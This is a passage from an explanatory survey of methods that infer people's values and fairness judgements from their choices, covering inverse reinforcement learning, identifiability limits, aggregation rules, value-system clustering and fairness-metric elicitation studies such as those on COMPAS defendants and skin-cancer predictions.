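Once the system has a grounding, it can estimate a person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. The method in the same paper works like this:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how an agent with these weights would behave.
3. Compare how often this agent and the real one take each action in each situation.
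4. Raise the weight of any value that the real agent serves better than the predicted one, and lower the weight of any value it serves less well.
5. Repeat until the two behave alike.

For example, if the real driver burns less fuel than the predicted driver, the weight of sustainability goes up.

The method assumes that everyone shares one grounding. The paper gives fairness as an example of a value for which this assumption can fail, citing its two meanings in the mutual aid communities. The method also assumes that people choose mainly by their values and that other considerations only break ties.

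Another assumption is that the score of a course of action is the sum of the scores of its steps. This works for fuel use but not very well for equality. Suppose a food van delivers 50 boxes to one village on Monday and 50 to another on Tuesday. Each day's delivery is completely unequal, so the daily scores add up to a poor equality score for the week, even though both villages received the same amount. The designer could avoid this by making each day's description include what each village has already received.

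Finally, the method assumes that a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on another. Someone who would never let a household fall below a minimum ration, whatever the benefit to others, doesn't reason this way.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The paper tests these algorithms in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise choose between actions such as evacuating people and preparing equipment. Their choices depend on how much they value professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The simulation includes six kinds of firefighter, ranging from one who cares only about proximity to one who cares only about professionalism.

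The algorithm learned the grounding from 10,000 pairs of action sequences and then recovered every firefighter's weights to within 0.002. The learned values also predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between randomly chosen sequences.

The conditions were very favourable, though. The researchers generated the firefighters' somewhat random behaviour with the same procedure that the algorithm uses to predict it. They also calculated how often each firefighter takes each action directly from the firefighter's decision rule, whereas with real people they would have to estimate this from limited observations.

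The second simulation uses a map based on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. This time the algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but did not always recover their weights. Three of the ten drivers show the range of results:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
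|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The second driver doesn't care about sustainability, yet the algorithm gives sustainability a weight of about 15%. This happens because routes that take longer in this network also tend to burn more fuel, so moving weight from efficiency to sustainability hardly changes which route is best. The researchers could see the error only because they had set the true weights. With a real driver, they would have seen only a perfect match between predicted and actual routes.

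The same thing could easily happen with allocation decisions. Suppose a system learns from a housing office where the poorest applicants have usually also waited the longest. It can't tell whether the office cares about need or about waiting time, which makes little difference as long as the two go together. But if many poor families then arrive and join the end of the queue, giving more weight to need leads to different decisions than giving more weight to waiting time. More records from the same office would not help much, but the researchers could invent cases in which the poorest applicants have not waited the longest and ask the staff about them.

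### Units and noise

Different groundings and weights can also produce the same choices. Suppose we measure travel time in units half as large, so that the efficiency scores of the two routes become −3.6 and −4.2. If we also reduce the weight of efficiency from 2 to 1, the totals are still −5.6 and −5.4. Efficiency now has the same weight as sustainability instead of twice the weight, although the driver's preferences haven't changed. A weight therefore means little until we know the units of the grounding. People can also make the same choice when they differ about what a value means, as with Ada and Cleo, the parents who chose the same child although they disagreed about both the meaning and the weight of equity.

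Real people add another difficulty, because they don't always choose the option that they value more. A common way to allow for this is the logistic choice model. If one option is better by d on some value, and that value is the only difference between the options, the probability of choosing it is:

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−c × w × d)]

Here w is the weight of the value, and c is the person's consistency. When c is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the better option.

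Only the product of consistency c and weight w affects the choices. A person with weight 2 and consistency 0.5 has a product of 1, and so does a person with weight 0.5 and consistency 2. If one option is better by one unit of equality, each of them chooses it 73% of the time. Their choice probabilities also match for every other size of difference, so we could not learn which of them cares more about equality by asking more questions of this kind.

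When a choice involves several values, the same consistency c multiplies all their weights, so the choices reveal the ratios between the weights. Someone with weights of 2 for equality and 1 for speed, and a consistency of 0.5, has products of 1 and 0.5. From these products, we can conclude that equality counts twice as much as speed in the units of this grounding, but we can't recover the individual weights.

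This matters for anyone who wants to compare domains. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned researchers against comparing such estimates directly between datasets. Suppose a survey produces these estimates, where case A and case B are two possible results for triage:

| | Equality | Speed |
|---|---|---|
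| Hiring | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Triage, case A | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Triage, case B | 1.2 | 0.3 |

In case A, both values may matter twice as much in triage as in hiring, or people may have answered the triage questions more consistently, perhaps because they found them easier or took them more seriously. In case B, equality has gained importance relative to speed. A difference in consistency alone can't explain this result, because it would have changed both numbers by the same factor.

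Swait and Louviere's test makes this comparison systematic. The researcher fits the model to each domain separately, then to both together, using the same weights for both and letting only the consistency differ. If the joint model fits almost as well, the data give no good reason to think the relative weights differ.

The test still requires the same units in both domains. One survey might measure equality by the gap in hiring rates and the other by the gap in survival rates, and it is hard to say whether a ten-point gap represents the same amount of equality in both. Researchers can try to convert both to money by estimating how much people would pay for a given improvement. Differences in how consistently people choose then cancel out, but the comparison assumes that money matters equally in both domains, which anyone who thinks medicine should not be for sale will probably reject.

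These problems would affect the experiment suggested earlier, in which some participants divide 12 units of medicine and others divide 12 units of bonus pay. If the estimated weight of need was larger for medicine, universalists could reply that those participants had only chosen more carefully. The researchers would have to show that need gained weight relative to contribution.

Noise can also distort comparisons between people. If someone answers in a hurry, in a second language, or differently from one day to the next, their estimated weights will be smaller for every value. If a designer averages the raw weights, this person has less influence on the result, although they may care as much as everyone else. Rescaling each person's weights to add up to 1 before averaging avoids this.

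### What behaviour alone can show

The logistic model assumes that people tend to choose what they value and that their mistakes are random. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about people's mistakes. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

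Imagine a housing officer who always offers the next flat to the person who has waited longest, but passes over everyone who applied on paper. Her behaviour has at least these explanations:

- She wants to reward waiting and overlooks the paper forms by mistake.
- She wants exactly what she does, including the exclusion of paper applicants, and makes no mistakes.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always chooses the worst action by her own standards.
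- She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.

All of these can predict the same future behaviour too, so it doesn't help to watch her for longer.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

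1. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the behaviour, by applying p to R. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than its simplest explanation.
2. From the behaviour, a short program can construct perfect rationality, perfect irrationality or a fixed routine. For perfect rationality, it sets the reward to 1 for whatever the officer does and 0 for everything else.
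3. These three explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest possible one.

"Slightly" here means by a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the officer. The explanation we would find most sensible, that she made a mistake, is likely to be more complex than the others because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions and cannot get them from behaviour alone. For example, we might assume that the officer did not mean to ignore the paper forms if she is embarrassed when someone shows her the pile.

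Other researchers have looked for assumptions that are weak enough to be plausible. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed either that people are close to rational or that the observer already knows what they want in some tasks and can learn their typical mistakes there. In simulations, learning people's mistakes sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake. But learning how people plan required replacing an exact planner with an approximate one, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

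Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. This is encouraging for cases like the Shanghai drivers, but the proof assumes that we know how the agent's choices depend on its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann deny that we know this, so the proof doesn't answer their argument.

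If the housing authority only wants a system that does what the officer would have done, it doesn't matter which explanation is true. But it probably wants the system to consider paper applicants if she overlooked them by accident, so it needs to know why she passed them over. The easiest way to find out is to ask her, and some researchers combine choices with written reasons when they estimate how people rank values. Her answer is useful only if we assume that she is reasonably honest and understands her own motives. It seems sensible to state and check this assumption, since the theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

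### Combining several people's weights

Even with accurate weights for every person, a system that makes one decision for everybody has to combine them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a family of rules that look for the value system closest to everyone's. The rules differ in how they measure closeness. In the simplest case, with one weight w per person, the rule chooses the x that minimises:

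|x − w₁|^p + |x − w₂|^p + … + |x − wₙ|^p

The designer chooses the number p, which is unrelated to the planner. When p is 1, the rule minimises the total distance from everyone, and the result is the median. When p is 2, the result is the mean. As p increases, large distances dominate the sum, and in the limit the rule minimises the distance from the person furthest away, so the result is the midpoint between the two extremes.

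Suppose five people give equality weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| Rule | Result | Total distance | Largest distance | Result if the last person reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Midpoint (p → ∞) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The last column shows why people might misreport their values. If the last person wants the result to be as close as possible to 0.9, exaggerating helps when the result is the mean or the midpoint. The first person has the opposite incentive and could report 0 instead of 0.1. If both exaggerate, the midpoint is 0.5 again, but it is now calculated from two false reports.

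With the median, neither of them gains anything by exaggerating. The last person is already above the median, so a higher report wouldn't change it, and a report low enough to change it would move it further from 0.9. This protection is weaker when there are several values, because their medians may not add up to 1. For example, if three people have weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each value is 0.3 and the total is 0.9. The designer then has to adjust the medians, and the simple argument that exaggeration gains nothing no longer applies to the adjusted results.

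The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are, but it is objectionable for the same reason. If the last person is the only wheelchair user on a housing panel, they may have excellent reasons for a weight of 0.9, but the median would be the same if they had said 0.3. The midpoint reflects their weight, but the three people in the middle could change theirs to anything between 0.1 and 0.9 without affecting the result.

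Choosing the rule is itself a judgement about fairness. Asking the five people to choose it only helps if they agree, because otherwise somebody needs another rule for combining their answers.

### Several value systems instead of one

Another option is not to force everyone into one value system. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, keep a shared grounding but divide people into groups with different weights. They judge the result by these measures:

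- Coherence is the share of comparisons on single values that the shared grounding gets right.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict, averaged over everyone.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices. It then adjusts each group's weights to fit its members and keep the groups distinct, and assigns everyone again. It prioritizes coherence so that it doesn't distort the meaning of a value to fit people's choices. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random, in case it is stuck with a poor division.

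Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on real choices by 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. With a single group, the learned weights predicted 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. With three groups, the figure was 84.5%:

| Main weight | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Choices predicted |
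|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time (0.70), with some comfort (0.26) | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost (0.89) | 38 | 81.6% |

The improvement is modest, equivalent to about one extra correct prediction for every three travellers, and adding groups usually improves the fit to the same choices anyway. The groups do seem to reflect something real, because business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, even though the algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trips. But this difference might have little to do with values. An employer often pays for a business trip, so the same person might choose the cheap train when travelling for leisure.

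The weight of comfort is more doubtful. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed, without asking the travellers, that a route is more comfortable if it has fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where a route was better in only one of these ways, they let the algorithm determine which route was more comfortable. With a single group, comfort then received a weight of 0.99, and time and cost received almost nothing. They suspect that the model exploited this freedom. Its comfort score could draw on all four features of a route, so it may have partly measured speed or price. Coherence was still 100%, because it only measured agreement with the researchers' own definitions.

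The researchers also partly decided the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed, from two to twelve. Their combined index, which divides conciseness by the share of choices that the weights fail to predict, was highest for two groups. But they preferred three because two groups predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than one group did.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of actions. People also compare sequences that the algorithm is currently considering, so that it learns about the situations its behaviour would lead to. In a simulation with 15 firefighters and five true value systems, the algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. It predicted 96.8% of preferences in new comparisons, compared with 91.5% for the earlier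 method. In a driving simulation with 14 true value systems, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences, compared with 77.1%.

The system is partly meant to merge similar people, so finding fewer groups than there are value systems isn't necessarily a failure. But stakeholders shouldn't treat the number of groups as the number of value systems in society. In some runs, the system learned the same behaviour for two groups that had different preferences.

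How useful the groups are depends on the decision. A route planner can offer each traveller the trains that suit their group, but a hospital that applies one triage rule to all its patients would still have to decide how much each group's values should count.

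## Experiments that build a fairness measure from people's comparisons

Many people can say which of two defendants deserves more leniency, even though most could not write down a formula for fairness. Some researchers use comparisons like this to estimate the formula. Yaghini and colleagues ask participants to compare people, while in an approach called metric elicitation, participants compare whole prediction systems.

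### Fifty-five questions about defendants

Yaghini and colleagues recruited 90 people (one figure caption gives 99) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants judged hypothetical defendants, whose details came from COMPAS records. Each participant answered three questionnaires, one for each part of the equality-of-opportunity condition:

1. Circumstance (5 questions). Is it ethically acceptable for a defendant's race to affect the decision? The other questions asked the same about gender, age, the charge (felony or lesser offence) and the number of prior convictions.
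2. Desert (25 questions). Which of two defendants deserves a more lenient decision? Participants saw these five attributes and the "true label", which showed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.
3. Utility (25 questions). Which of two defendants benefits more from the algorithm's decision? Here participants also saw whether the algorithm had predicted a high or low risk.

In each comparison, participants chose one of two defendants and marked the choice as "clearly" or "possibly", with no neutral option. The two defendants differed in at most two attributes, which made them easier to compare.

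Some participants objected that nobody knows at the time of the decision who will reoffend. For the same reason, a court could use the resulting measure to check past decisions but not to make new ones.

### Estimating and pooling the weights

Yaghini and colleagues assume that a participant's desert score for each defendant is a weighted sum of the attributes. As in the logistic choice model, the participant usually but not always chooses the higher score. The formula here is a probit model:

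P(choosing the first) = Φ(score of the first − score of the second)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%.

Suppose a participant sees four pairs that differ only in the charge, and three times she answers that the defendant with the lesser charge "possibly" deserves more leniency. The felony weight that makes her answers most likely is −0.67, because Φ(0.67) is 75%. If she had favoured the lesser charge all four times, a more negative weight would always fit better, so the estimate would fall without limit. Yaghini and colleagues prevent this by capping the sum of the squared weights at 1.

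A computer searches for the weights that best fit all 25 answers. The model doubles the difference in scores when the answer is "clearly", so weights that contradict a confident answer fit much worse. For example, if the weights put the chosen defendant 0.5 behind the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 31% when the answer is "possibly" but only 16% when it is "clearly".

The researchers chose 25 questions because that many were enough to recover simulated participants' weights with about 90% accuracy. But the simulated participants followed the probit model, so this doesn't show that the model fits real people.

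The model also treats utility as a weighted sum, which seems too simple. Participants generally thought that a high-risk prediction especially harms someone with a short record who will not reoffend. A weighted sum can't represent this, because in it a high-risk prediction lowers everyone's utility by the same amount.

Yaghini and colleagues tried two methods of combining the participants' views. The first classifies an attribute as circumstance if more than half of the participants do, and takes simple averages of the desert and utility weights. The second treats each person's weights as a variation on a shared set. It estimates the personal and shared weights together, keeping each person's weights within a fixed distance of the shared ones. The two methods gave similar results, except that the second put much more weight on prior convictions, on which most participants agreed.

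Both methods produce a single set of weights, even where people disagree, unlike the 2025 algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which keeps several groups.

### What the comparisons implied

These are the average weights:

| Attribute | Desert | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Felony charge | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Will reoffend (true label) | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Each prior conviction | −0.25 | −0.08 |
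| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Not white | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Predicted high risk | not shown | −0.43 |

The paper's text swaps the desert weights that its table gives for the charge and prior convictions, but the paper's breakdowns by age, gender and politics agree with the table.

Equalised odds assumes that what someone deserves depends only on whether they will reoffend. These participants gave slightly more weight to the charge than to reoffending, so equalised odds doesn't describe their view well.

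Yaghini and colleagues were surprised that the charge had a larger weight than prior convictions. But a charge is either a felony or not, while one defendant may have several more convictions than another. If the weight of −0.25 applies to each prior conviction, as their description of the data suggests, two extra convictions (−0.50) outweigh a felony charge.

The averages also depend on who took part. Participants under 40 gave youth a weight of 0.18, while older participants gave it −0.03. The average of 0.13 is close to the younger group's figure because about 77% of participants were under 40. Similarly, liberals gave being non-white a weight of 0.16 and conservatives 0.01, and the sample was 65% liberal and 24% conservative. The conservative figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about 22 people.

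### Race and gender

In the first questionnaire, most participants said that race and gender should not affect the decision. Yet they gave some weight to both when they compared defendants. The effects are small. The average weights imply a 54% chance of choosing the non-white defendant if two defendants differ only in race, and a 58% chance of choosing the woman if they differ only in gender.

This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because a majority decides what counts as circumstance, while the weights are averages. If 70% of participants gave race no weight and the other 30% gave it a weight of 0.37, the average would be 0.11.

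The lack of a neutral answer may also have contributed, since participants had to favour someone even if the only difference was race. Yaghini and colleagues repeated the desert questionnaire with a neutral option and found no significant change in the weights, but with only 20 participants they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

Other participants seem to have had moral reasons. Some wrote that the justice system is biased against minorities, so prior convictions partly reflect that bias. Someone who believes this can reject race as a reason for punishment and still want to correct for its effect on a person's record. With the average weights, being non-white offsets slightly less than half of one prior conviction.

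If participants favoured non-white defendants only because they had to choose someone, the system should ignore the weight, but if they were correcting for biased records, the weight expresses something they value. The weight is 0.11 in either case, so researchers would have to ask participants why they chose as they did.

The finding also causes a problem for the fairness condition, because race now counts both as circumstance, which should not affect the outcome, and as part of desert, which may. Yaghini and colleagues' demonstration calls defendants deserving if their desert score is above the median for people in the same circumstances. This cancels out the race and gender weights. For example, every non-white woman gets the same additions to her score, so the median for non-white women rises by the same amount. But about half of every group then counts as deserving, no matter how its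 members' records compare with those of other groups.

They then trained a classifier with their fairness measure and compared it with classifiers that used existing methods. Theirs equalised utility between groups best. However, they measured utility with the weights they had learned, so this result mainly shows that the training worked.

### Metric elicitation

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, start from comparisons between systems. They assume that a person judges a system by a cost, with lower being better:

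Cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × penalty for group differences

With two possible predictions, the error score is a weighted sum of the overall false positive and false negative rates. The penalty is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in these two rates. The trade-off λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the gaps matter.

For example, suppose someone gives false positives a weight of 0.6 and false negatives 0.8, and gives the gaps in these rates weights of 0.8 and 0.6. If the two groups are the same size and have equal base rates, two systems might compare like this:

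| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (group 1, group 2) | 10%, 10% | 20%, 10% |
| False negative rate (group 1, group 2) | 30%, 30% | 10%, 20% |
| Cost of errors | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Penalty for group differences | 0 | 0.14 |

System A treats the groups equally but has the higher cost of errors. The two systems' total costs are equal when λ is 0.39, so a person who prefers A must have a higher λ. The next question can use a pair of systems whose total costs are equal at a different λ, such as 0.7. Each answer narrows the range of possible λ values, as in binary search.

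At first, the researcher knows none of these numbers, so the method finds them in stages:

1. Cost of errors. Both groups have the same error rates in every system, so the penalty is zero. The systems lie on a circle in a graph of the two error rates, and the person's favourite point on it reveals the ratio between the error weights. Every four comparisons halve the part of the circle where this point could be.
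2. Penalty for group differences. One group now gets a system that flags everyone or nobody. The researcher therefore knows which group has the higher rate, so the absolute difference becomes ordinary subtraction. Two more searches reveal the weights of the gaps.
3. Trade-off. For any candidate λ, the method calculates which system to show. Comparing the systems for two candidates indicates where to search next, until only a narrow range is left.

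The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. In their simulations, Hiranandani and colleagues stopped each search at a tolerance of 0.001. By their formula, that tolerance requires about 550 questions for two groups, 1,230 for three groups, and nearly 68,000 for five groups and five possible predictions. A tolerance of 0.05 still requires about 250 questions for two groups, far more than the 55 in the study of defendants.

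The method's guarantee relies on these assumptions, among others:

- The person's cost has this form and stays the same throughout.
- They answer correctly unless the two systems are almost tied.
- The groups don't overlap, and the researcher knows who belongs to each.
- The person cares about both errors and group differences, so λ is not 0 or 1.

The last assumption excludes anyone who thinks that no reduction in errors could justify a gap. With two groups, the cost formula penalises a gap equally whichever group is worse off, although some people may mind more if the disadvantaged group is worse off. The formula also generally can't represent demographic parity, the criterion that best fitted people's judgements in the study by Srivastava and colleagues.

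The questions may be the biggest obstacle. In the simulations, the first stage uses systems with error rates between 30% and 70%. In the second, a system might flag every member of one group, and in the third, one group has error rates of at least 50%. A person might reasonably refuse to use any of these systems, and it's unclear whether their choices between them would be a good guide to their preferences among systems they would accept. The method recovered the simulated respondents' weights accurately, but those respondents had no such difficulty.

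Hiranandani and colleagues also suggest that a website could deploy two systems and treat the one with more user engagement as preferred. This seems a poor way to learn about fairness, because people whom a system wrongly rejects may leave, and those who stay may not know how it treats anyone else.

In the original formula, a 20-point gap is twice as bad as a 10-point gap. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, allow squared differences, which make the larger gap four times as bad. They learn the slope of the curve at several points and combine the results.

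Their simulations suggest that getting the weights right matters. They used each measure to rank classifiers on two standard datasets, then compared the rankings with those of a simulated person who cared about squared differences. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, a measure that weighted all errors and gaps equally scored 0.38 and 0.50. The 2020 method scored about 0.96 on both datasets, and the new one scored over 0.99.

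### A trial with ten people

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, tried a simpler version of the first stage on real people. Participants compared cancer-diagnosis systems that differed in how many cancers they missed and how many healthy patients they labelled as high risk. The trial did not divide patients into groups, so it did not test whether the method can learn views about fairness.

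Ten people took part, all between 25 and 28 years old, and all were graduate students or already had a postgraduate degree. One sentence in the thesis mentions fifteen subjects, but fifteen is the number of test questions each person answered after the search.

The estimated weights made a missed cancer 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. For six of the ten people, it was six or seven times as bad. The weights correctly predicted 73% to 100% of each person's test answers, and 136 of the 150 answers overall.

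Hiranandani acknowledges that there was no baseline to compare this result with. The test systems were drawn at random from a circle of possible results. If they were evenly spread, one system would be better on both kinds of error in about half of the pairs, and any positive weights would predict the choice in those pairs. Even the rule "choose the system that misses fewer cancers" would agree with a weight ratio of seven about 95% of the time. The test therefore can't show that the exact weights are right.

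The interviews better support asking people to compare systems. None of the participants could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, and they found comparing systems easier. Some also wanted to know the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment and the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. This information might have changed their weights.

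### Learning which people are comparable

A system can have equal error rates for men and women and still treat two almost identical applicants very differently. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring a system to treat similar people similarly:

difference between their outcomes ≤ L × distance between them

If L is 2 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their scores may differ by at most 0.1. The hard part is defining a distance that ignores irrelevant differences, such as gender in a job application.

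*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods. In the first, EXPLORE, people say whether two cases are comparable. The method represents each case as a list of numbers and learns from the answers how much a difference in each number should add to the distance d between two cases. It assumes that people answer "comparable" with probability 2/(1 + exp(d)), which is 100% at a distance of 0, 54% at 1 and 9% at 3.

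The second method, FACE, uses whole groups of comparable cases, such as sentences that differ only in a person's name. It finds the main ways in which the members of a group differ and leaves these differences out of the distance. This works well if the groups are accurate. But if the comparable applicants also differ in experience, FACE may leave out experience too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend EXPLORE when people agree less about which cases are comparable.

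Both methods aim to capture what people agree on. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree more than they disagree. This assumption is plausible for names on job applications, but the split between liberals and conservatives over race suggests that it may not hold for criminal justice.

### From describing to justifying

The main objection to all these methods is that people's judgments about fairness may be wrong. If most participants had thought that non-white defendants deserved less leniency, the probit model would have produced a negative weight. More participants or a better model would only have measured the prejudice more precisely.

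The law may also forbid acting on a judgement, even a defensible one. US law, for example, requires the federal sentencing guidelines to be neutral as to offenders' race and sex, so the guidelines couldn't include the extra leniency for women and non-white defendants that the comparisons implied.

Setting the race weight to zero might distort what the participants meant. If they favoured non-white defendants because they considered conviction records biased, this would remove their correction for that bias but keep the full penalty for prior convictions. It would be better to ask them how much prior convictions should count if the system may not consider race.

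Yaghini and colleagues accept much of this objection. They don't recommend settling moral dilemmas by crowdsourcing, and they say a simple majority should not determine a minority's rights. For real decisions, they want affected people, experts and policymakers to deliberate together. They suggest that the opinions of people who have more at stake, or whom earlier decisions excluded, might sometimes get more weight. They also want a way to overrule opinions that break the law, violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes.

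But overruling some opinions requires a standard from outside the survey. Someone who rejects the weight for race as a bias but keeps the weight for the charge is making their own moral judgement. The questionnaires also limit which opinions people can express. Yaghini and colleagues note that many scholars want to ban risk assessment tools from criminal justice entirely, but a participant who agrees can't say so by choosing between two defendants.

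The best argument for asking the public to choose a fairness formula is that leaving the choice to engineers isn't neutral either. Yaghini and colleagues argue that the complexity of real cases doesn't justify picking a formula arbitrarily. Ordinary people may also notice things that designers overlook, such as bias in conviction records.

Another argument for asking people is that they should have a say in the public rules that govern them. This is a good reason to ask defendants, victims and local residents, but a weaker reason to ask Mechanical Turk workers who may never be affected. The sample also underrepresented Black and Hispanic people, who made up 9% and 4% of it, compared with 13% and 18% of the US population.

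People's comparisons are therefore useful evidence about fairness, but they deserve more trust if people stand by them after reflection. Researchers could show participants that they had called race irrelevant and then favoured non-white defendants, and ask which answer, if any, they want to change. Someone might keep both and explain that police arrest minorities more readily for the same conduct. Others could check that explanation against evidence about policing, but they couldn't check a weight of 0.11 in the same way.

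## Experiments and surveys that change the domain or the people asked

The participants in Yaghini and colleagues' study judged only defendants, so their weights can't show whether they would want the same kind of fairness from a hospital or a bank. Other researchers have asked the same questions about different domains or of different groups of people. If the meaning of fairness depends on the domain, the answers should differ between domains.

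### Crime prediction and skin cancer prediction

Srivastava and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to judge predictions of reoffending and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Before the study, they registered that they expected most people to want equal false positive or false negative rates for reoffending, based on the COMPAS dispute. For skin cancer, they expected people to want equal accuracy, because medical research has relied largely on white men and its results may work less well for everyone else.

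In each test, a participant saw ten hypothetical people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and the predictions that two algorithms made about them. Both algorithms had the same overall accuracy. The participant said which one was more discriminatory, and the researchers used the answers to choose between these criteria:

- Demographic parity: equal rates of positive predictions.
- Error parity: the algorithm is wrong equally often in every group.
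- False discovery parity, which amounts to predictive parity.
- False negative parity, the half of equalised odds that concerns missed cases.

There were 9,262 possible tests. In simulations, it took at least 600 randomly chosen tests to identify the criterion that a simulated participant was following. An adaptive procedure, which chooses each test in light of the earlier answers, needed only about 20:

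1. Give each criterion a probability of 25%.
2. For every available test, calculate how likely a follower of each criterion would be to pick each algorithm. The model assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own criterion.
3. Choose the test whose answer should do most to concentrate the probability on a few criteria.
4. After the answer, multiply the probability of each criterion by the chance that its follower would have given that answer, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.
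5. Repeat, up to 20 times.

Suppose that followers of demographic parity and error parity would pick the first algorithm 80% of the time, and followers of the other two criteria 20% of the time. If the participant picks it, the first two criteria rise to 40% each and the others fall to 10%. The next test should then separate the two leaders. With three such tests, each dividing the criteria into different pairs, a participant who always sides with demographic parity would produce these probabilities:

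| | Start | After test 1 | After test 2 | After test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 25% | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Error parity | 25% | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| False discovery parity | 25% | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| False negative parity | 25% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

Real tests rarely separate the criteria this sharply, which is presumably why the procedure needs about 20. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched if one criterion ended above 80%:

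| | Crime prediction | Skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

Both expectations failed. The seven-point difference in support for demographic parity could easily be due to chance with 100 people per domain.

### Why demographic parity may have won

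Srivastava and colleagues simulated random clicking and found that it did not favour demographic parity, so it doesn't explain the result. But demographic parity is also by far the easiest criterion to check. A participant only has to count how many people of each race or gender the algorithm labels as likely to reoffend. To compare false negative rates, they must find the people in each group who did reoffend, count how many of them each algorithm missed, and divide. Ten people split by race and gender also make very small groups, so one person can determine a group's entire error rate.

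One participant explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend." The participant may believe that predictions should be spread evenly, or may not have looked at who actually reoffended.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a second interface, which calculated the measures for participants. They tested it on 20 people per domain. Seventeen still matched demographic parity for crime prediction, but only nine did for skin cancer. The paper describes this as a majority in both domains, but nine out of 20 is less than half. If the domain made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about one time in 50. So the domains may differ after all when people don't have to do the arithmetic, but the sample was small and the result needs repeating.

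The results also depend on which fairness criteria are tested. The main experiment left out equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. An algorithm that wrongly flags many members of one group will often flag more of that group overall, so someone who objects to the false positives could appear to support demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues also ran a version that replaced demographic parity with other criteria, including equal false positive rates. Most participants in that version could not be confidently matched to any of the criteria, which makes it less likely that the apparent support for demographic parity came from people following one of the added criteria.

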